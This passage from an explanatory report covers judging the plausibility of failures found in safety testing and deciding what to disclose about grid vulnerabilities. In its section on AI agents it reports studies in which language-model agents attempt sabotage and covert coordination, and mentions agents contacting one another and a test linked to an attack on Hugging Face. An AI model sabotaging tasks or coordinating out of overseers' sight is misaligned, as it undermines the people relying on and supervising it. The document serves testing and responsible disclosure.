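*WorldOracle* (2026) reports much better agreement. Its 119 participants compared pairs of predicted robot and hand movements, and their choices matched four automatic measures 88 to 93 percent of the time. But they could see a recording of what had really happened. No such recording exists for a failure that has never happened, so the result probably doesn't apply to such failures.

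Comparisons with real crashes would be more convincing. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compared simulated crashes with the crash record of a real roundabout. A match supports the simulator as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular simulated crash could happen.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulators also ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives a formula for a slower car that cuts in. If that car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

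$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 15 metres counts against the automated car, and one after a cut-in at 10 metres doesn't.

This standard separates avoidable from unavoidable crashes, but it doesn't measure plausibility. Drivers do cut in at 10 metres, and the people in the car behind are in danger whoever is at fault.

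### Failures without a precedent

Likelihoods and most realism scores come from ordinary data, so they are least reliable for the events a search looks for. For example, a normal distribution gives an event 6 standard deviations above the mean a probability of about one in a billion. A Student distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation gives it about one in 1,890. A hundred observations from either distribution would usually include nothing beyond 4 standard deviations, so they may not show which distribution is right.

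A reviewer who rejected everything without a precedent would also have rejected the 2025 Iberian blackout, the first of its kind in continental Europe.

One way to judge whether a found failure is plausible is to look for precedents for each condition it requires. Suppose a failure needs three conditions, each present in 1 percent of hours. They would coincide for about one hour every 114 years if they are independent, but could coincide for as many as 88 hours a year if they share a cause. Past data may not reveal a shared cause, but an engineer can look for one.

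Another way to judge plausibility is to model the mechanism behind a driver's behavior. Rahmani and colleagues describe drift-diffusion models, in which a driver gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to act. Researchers can fit these models to ordinary reaction times and use them to predict the rare late reactions that lead to crashes. Such a model is a better basis for extrapolation than a curve fitted to past reactions, but it fails if drivers in an emergency do something the model leaves out.

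More data on dangerous events would also help, though it won't cover an event that has never happened. Montali and colleagues suggest mining recordings for close calls and collisions, and Rahmani and colleagues mention a collection of 2,000 accident videos labelled with where drivers look.

These replies reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. A tester should therefore use likelihood to decide which failures to examine first, but should not discard a severe failure because it seems unlikely.

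### Substitutes for likelihood with AI agents

Groups of adaptive AI agents have no nominal distribution. Nobody knows how often agents will adopt a given strategy, and that frequency can change with the next model. Testers can instead examine whether the behavior benefits the agents that adopt it, how small a change triggers it and how widely it recurs.

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a program that alters text games to bring out behaviors such as sabotage or covert coordination. The program discards games in which normal play already wins, so that the targeted behavior offers some advantage. Behavior is more plausible when the agent gains from it, especially if it persists in equilibrium. But this test would have rejected the unreviewed favors that Choudhury and colleagues observed, since the agents gained nothing by helping.

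A tester can measure what triggers a behavior by comparing each altered game with a matching unaltered one. The alterations in *Fig* raised the rate of attempts by 10.9 percent on average, and models attempted the behavior in 45.2 percent of all episodes. Many attempts would therefore probably have occurred without the alterations, which makes those attempts more plausible.

The size of a change also depends on the starting point. The July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face used unsolved tasks and weaker safeguards, conditions that were extreme compared with ordinary use of ChatGPT but normal for that test.

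To test whether failures recur, Gu and colleagues ran five models three times on each scenario. On average, 71 percent of the scenarios for a given behavior produced at least one attempt at it, but only 8 of 24 did for covert coordination. Three runs per model would usually miss a rare failure. Reproducing a failure with new wordings and random seeds shows that it doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

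Whether a failure recurs across different companies' models is less important, because a failure in one model is enough if that model runs in thousands of copies. For example, OpenAI attributes its agents' tendency to contact one another to how it trained them, so other companies' models might never have done it.

The other participants in such tests also need checking for realism. In *Fig*, human reviewers judged 13 of 30 episodes realistic when the opponents were fully scripted, compared with 29 of 30 when the opponents followed a script only at set triggers and a language model made their other decisions.

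Automatic checks can miss bias in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted defects in simulated users of AI agents. The best measure from each of three test suites always scored a sound simulator above one with a defect in the users' profiles. When the defect made users favor one agent, the same comparison was correct only 42 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) takes the safer approach of comparing simulated users with real ones, including how they rate the agents.

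### Sorting 1,000 found failures

Suppose a driving search has found 1,000 failures after the tester merges duplicate crashes, and 250 of them could really happen, although the tester doesn't know which. The 47 percent survival rate used in the third step comes from the lane-keeping study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Removed | Left | Real dangers removed | A real danger it could remove |
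|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check physical limits | 200 | 800 | 4 | An emergency stop harder than the assumed limit |
| Repeat ten times with new seeds | 100 | 700 | 10 | A fault that appears in 5 percent of runs |
| Rerun in a better simulator | 371 | 329 | 30 | A crash caused by glare that the second simulator omits |
| Replace the other drivers and ask reviewers | 109 | 220 | 30 | A reaction to something drivers have never met before |
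| Apply the competent-driver standard | 50 | 170 | 40 | A common cut-in that leaves no time to brake |

The faster steps come first. The repeats take 133 hours at one minute per run. The better simulator needs two hours per run, so it takes 1,400 hours for 700 failures, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole batch.

The procedure raises the share of real dangers from 25 to 80 percent, but it also removes 114 of the 250 real dangers. The tester should report the 50 crashes that no competent driver could avoid to whoever can prevent them by other means, such as lower speed limits. The tester should also examine a random sample of the 780 failures that the first four steps removed. In this batch, a sample of 30 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one real danger. Finding one would be a reason to loosen the step that removed it.

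The remaining 170 failures are then ranked by likelihood, and none are removed. A physically possible failure that could kill many people should stay on the list even if reviewers find the behavior strange.

For a group of AI agents, the tester replaces the physical check with a check that the real tools and permissions would allow each action, and skips the competent-driver step because no comparable standard exists. The tester can then rank the remaining failures by whether the agents gain from the behavior, how small a change triggers it and how widely it recurs. A severe failure that ranks low on all three should still be tested at least once in the setting where the agents will work, using isolated copies of the outside services.

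## Deciding what to publish

After a tester has sorted the results, the remaining failures are the ones most likely to be real. The people who can repair the system need that list, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cause one of the failures. This problem is small for a car maker that finds a fault in its own software, because the company can fix the fault before telling anyone. It is much larger for a power grid, where repairs can take years and many companies own the equipment. The best-documented disputes about this problem concern the US grid.

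### What a researcher can release

A search produces several things, and a researcher can publish some of them without the others.

| Item | What an attacker gains | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An idea, which still needs a program and data on a real system | They can check it and improve it |
| Code | Less programming, but still no data | They can reproduce the results and test their own systems |
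| Results on an artificial system | The general kind of weakness, with no real location | They can compare methods fairly |
| Results on a real system | A list of targets | Owners learn what to repair |
| Repair | A hint about systems that don't have it yet | Other owners can copy it |

In their study of outages that trigger further failures, Chio and colleagues put their code on GitHub and reported results for 18 networks from a public benchmark library. They ran everything on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a lack of computing power would not stop an attacker. The main obstacle is getting accurate data on a real grid, which is a good reason to guard that data more closely than the code.

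One of the 18 benchmark networks is the simplified model of the western US grid, and a list of its worst lines could point towards real ones. Publishing results on a network like that needs more care than publishing results on an invented one.

The method and code are riskier to publish when the agents are language models. An attacker can often rent the models the researchers tested, so a program that automates the attack may be all they need.

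### Artificial grids

Researchers can publish every detail of an artificial grid's worst outages, because its lines don't exist. Designers usually start from public data, placing demand where people live and power stations where records list them. They then add lines until the network resembles real grids in measures such as line length and the number of lines per substation, and check that it can deliver power without overloading any equipment.

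These comparisons mostly concern typical values, but a worst-case search looks for exceptions. Suppose two grids each have 100 substations and 130 lines. Eight lines connect the eastern and western halves of the first grid, and three connect those of the second. The average substation has 2.6 lines in both grids, but losing three lines can separate the halves only in the second.

An artificial grid is useful for comparing algorithms, such as checking whether one misses outages that another finds. Results from it are weak evidence of how much demand a real grid would fail to serve. Benchmarks built for steady power-flow calculations also omit the protection settings that mattered in the 2025 Iberian blackout. A researcher can test whether the comparison holds on a real grid by repeating it there under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing only whether the ranking of the algorithms changed.

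### A paper that alarmed Congress

In *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* (2009), Wang and Rong of Dalian University of Technology in China used data on the US grid to simulate how one failure could trigger others. They argued that attacks on lightly loaded points could do disproportionate damage.

The paper attracted little attention until *New Scientist* wrote about it six months later. A spokesman for the US Department of Homeland Security then said the department had not reviewed the research but was "very interested in the findings", according to IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid*.

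In March 2010, the military strategist Larry Wortzel told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a Chinese academic paper explained how to bring down the entire US power grid by attacking a small part of it. Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US* quotes him. China Digital Times' *Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S* (2010) attributes the panic that followed to a misreading of the paper.

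Wang told the *New York Times* that he was looking for weaknesses in order to protect grids. According to Memex's *For ‘attack’ read ‘protect’*, American scientists who read the paper agreed that it was a conventional exercise and could not be used to take down a grid. The paper's model included the connections between points but not the physical laws that determine how power flows. After the testimony, the University of Vermont publicized research by Paul Hines, which drew headlines about how hard the grid is to crash.

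The case supports openness in one respect, because other scientists could read the paper and judge its claims. It also suggests that a paper about attacks should state what its model leaves out and what an attacker would still need, in words that a legislator's staff can understand.

### The leaked substation analysis

In early 2013, Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US transmission grid, told his staff to identify critical substations and simulate their loss. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), staff feared the results could help terrorists. Wellinghoff wanted owners to see the results so they could improve security. He restricted access to the analysis after two senior officials raised concerns, according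 to FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014).

In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the main conclusion, that losing nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations could cause a long coast-to-coast blackout. It named no substations. FERC's acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, said that the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility" (Courthouse News). Senator Lisa Murkowski objected that even the numbers and regions could provide a "road map" for attackers (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Sen. Murkowski*, 2014).

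The Department of Energy's inspector general warned that the analysis might contain classified information. In August 2014, the department decided that it did not, partly because the result depended on very unlikely assumptions. These included peak output at the targeted power stations, the failure of every relevant safety system and no ability to restore the lost substations. Even then, the grid would have split into separate powered areas instead of going completely dark.

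Experts at FERC and two federal departments also said that classifying the analysis would stop the government from sharing it with the industry. The DOE Office of Inspector General replied that the government could give industry staff security clearances. LaFleur herself said that marking information as secure made it harder to work with power companies, according to Morning Consult's *FERC Meeting* (2014).

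Some FERC staff said that the presentation to industry had shown potentially devastating effects, but FERC called the same scenarios hypothetical when it asked for the classification decision. The public could not judge which description was fairer, because secrecy had kept outside scientists from checking the analysis and the leak revealed its conclusion without the details they needed.

It is also unclear whether the leak led to any repairs. Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) reports that grid operators had to draft new physical security standards. But FERC had issued that order a few days before the article appeared, after gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013.

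### The US rules in 2026

Congress later passed a law on grid information that RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* calls both a vindication and a rebuke of Wellinghoff's campaign. FERC implemented it through its *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). The regulations in force in July 2026 are in eCFR's *Part 388—Information and Requests* (2026).

The rule protects "critical energy/electric infrastructure information". This includes specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a facility's general location. Protection lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Even after it lapses, the information stays private until an official decides otherwise.

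A researcher can apply for access by explaining why the work needs the information and whether anything else could replace it. An official weighs that need against the sensitivity of the information. The researcher must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and FERC may audit compliance. FERC employees who knowingly leak the information can be fired or referred for prosecution.

The rule covers only information that a federal agency produces or receives. If a university researcher calculates a real grid's worst outages from public data and doesn't send the results to a federal agency, the rule leaves the decision to publish to the researcher.

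Six grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC in June 2026 to close other gaps. They point out in ISO New England's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) that grid models often include neighboring regions, so someone may still get a strict operator's data from a neighbor with weaker rules. The petitioners want recipients to confirm that they follow specific security standards.

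The number of recipients makes this harder. New York's grid operator alone has processed between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year. If each recipient independently had a 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 10 percent with 10 recipients and 87 percent with 200. In one leak in 2022, hackers broke into an engineering firm and exposed transmission data and model files from several utility projects.

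The petitioners also worry that AI could combine disclosures that each seem harmless. Although grid companies have an interest in tight rules because they own the equipment at risk, they also ask FERC to preserve timely access for researchers and warn that excessive protection could hold back work on reliability.

### Private reports before publication

Software researchers often handle the same dilemma with staged disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and agree on a deadline, commonly about 90 days. They publish when a fix is available or the deadline passes. The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act, while users get a chance to install the fix before the flaw is published.

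Publishing after a fixed deadline works best when one organization can write a fix and send it to everyone. A power grid's worst set of outages may involve lines owned by three companies, each of which meets its own obligations. Replacing a large transformer or building another line can take years, so publishing after 90 days would reveal the weakness long before anyone could remove it. The researcher can instead set the first deadline for putting temporary protection in place, such as guards, spare equipment or lower limits on power flows.

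If a supervisor publishes a plausible shock that would ruin a particular bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, even without an attacker. The supervisor can instead publish the method and the combined results, and tell each bank its own worst case privately.

Developers can also give people access to the flaw-finding tool in stages. The model that Anthropic's group of agents used to find security flaws in open-source projects could also be used by an attacker. A developer can offer such a model first to people who maintain widely used software, and make the general version refuse requests to exploit flaws. This gives defenders a head start, but helps only those who can make repairs quickly. It also shuts out independent researchers and small software projects unless the developer has a way to approve them.

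### When publication reduces the risk

Suppose a weakness has a small yearly chance a of a deliberate attack, and owners need T years to repair it. The chance of an attack before the repair is about aT. Publication raises the yearly chance to a′ but may shorten the repair to T′ years, so it reduces the risk only if

$$\frac{a'}{a}<\frac{T}{T'}$$

The table shows an example with invented numbers.

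| Choice | Yearly chance of attack | Years to repair | Chance of attack before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0.5% | 10 | 5% |
| Tell the owners privately | 0.6% | 4 | 2.4% |
| Publish the list | 2% | 2 | 4% |

Telling the owners privately is best here. If they ignored the warning and still took ten years to make the repair, the risk would be about 6 percent, and publication would be better. But if the repair took four years regardless of public pressure, publication would raise the risk to about 8 percent. The argument for publishing real targets therefore depends on owners who could act quickly but won't without public pressure.

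Nobody has measured these quantities for a power grid. Neither the 2009 paper nor the 2014 article provides evidence that publication caused an attack, but a lack of attacks proves little when attacks are rare. Even if an article doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of twelve years without one would still be 78 percent. The evidence that secrecy slows repairs is also limited, because it consists mainly of officials' statements about how hard it is to share protected information, not a comparison of repair times.

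There is a stronger case for publishing methods, code and artificial test systems than for naming components of a real system that nobody can repair soon. Publishing the methods, code and test systems lets outsiders find mistakes, while an attacker still lacks the data about the real system.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Check that the failure is plausible, and write down the assumptions it depends on. Anyone who receives the result should receive the assumptions too.
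2. Tell the people who can repair it. If no single owner can, tell the regulator or another body that can bring the owners together.
3. Ask someone outside the project to try to identify real components from the draft, using only public information. If that person succeeds, remove more detail and repeat the test.
4. Publish the method, the code and the results on artificial systems, unless they would work against a real system without further data. For attacks on AI agents, wait until the affected developers have had time to respond.
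5. Compare the repair times with and without publication of the real results. Someone other than the researcher and the owner should make this comparison, because one benefits from publishing and the other from silence.
6. Set a date to review whatever remains secret. If the owners have done nothing by then, publish the fact that a serious weakness remains and who is responsible for it, but not where it is.
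7. Publish the repair once most of the affected systems have it, and warn the remaining owners beforehand.

The review date should depend on how quickly the system changes. A review after five years may suit a transmission line that will stand for decades. A review after each update makes more sense for a group of AI agents whose models change every two months, because the old list may no longer describe the group's failures.
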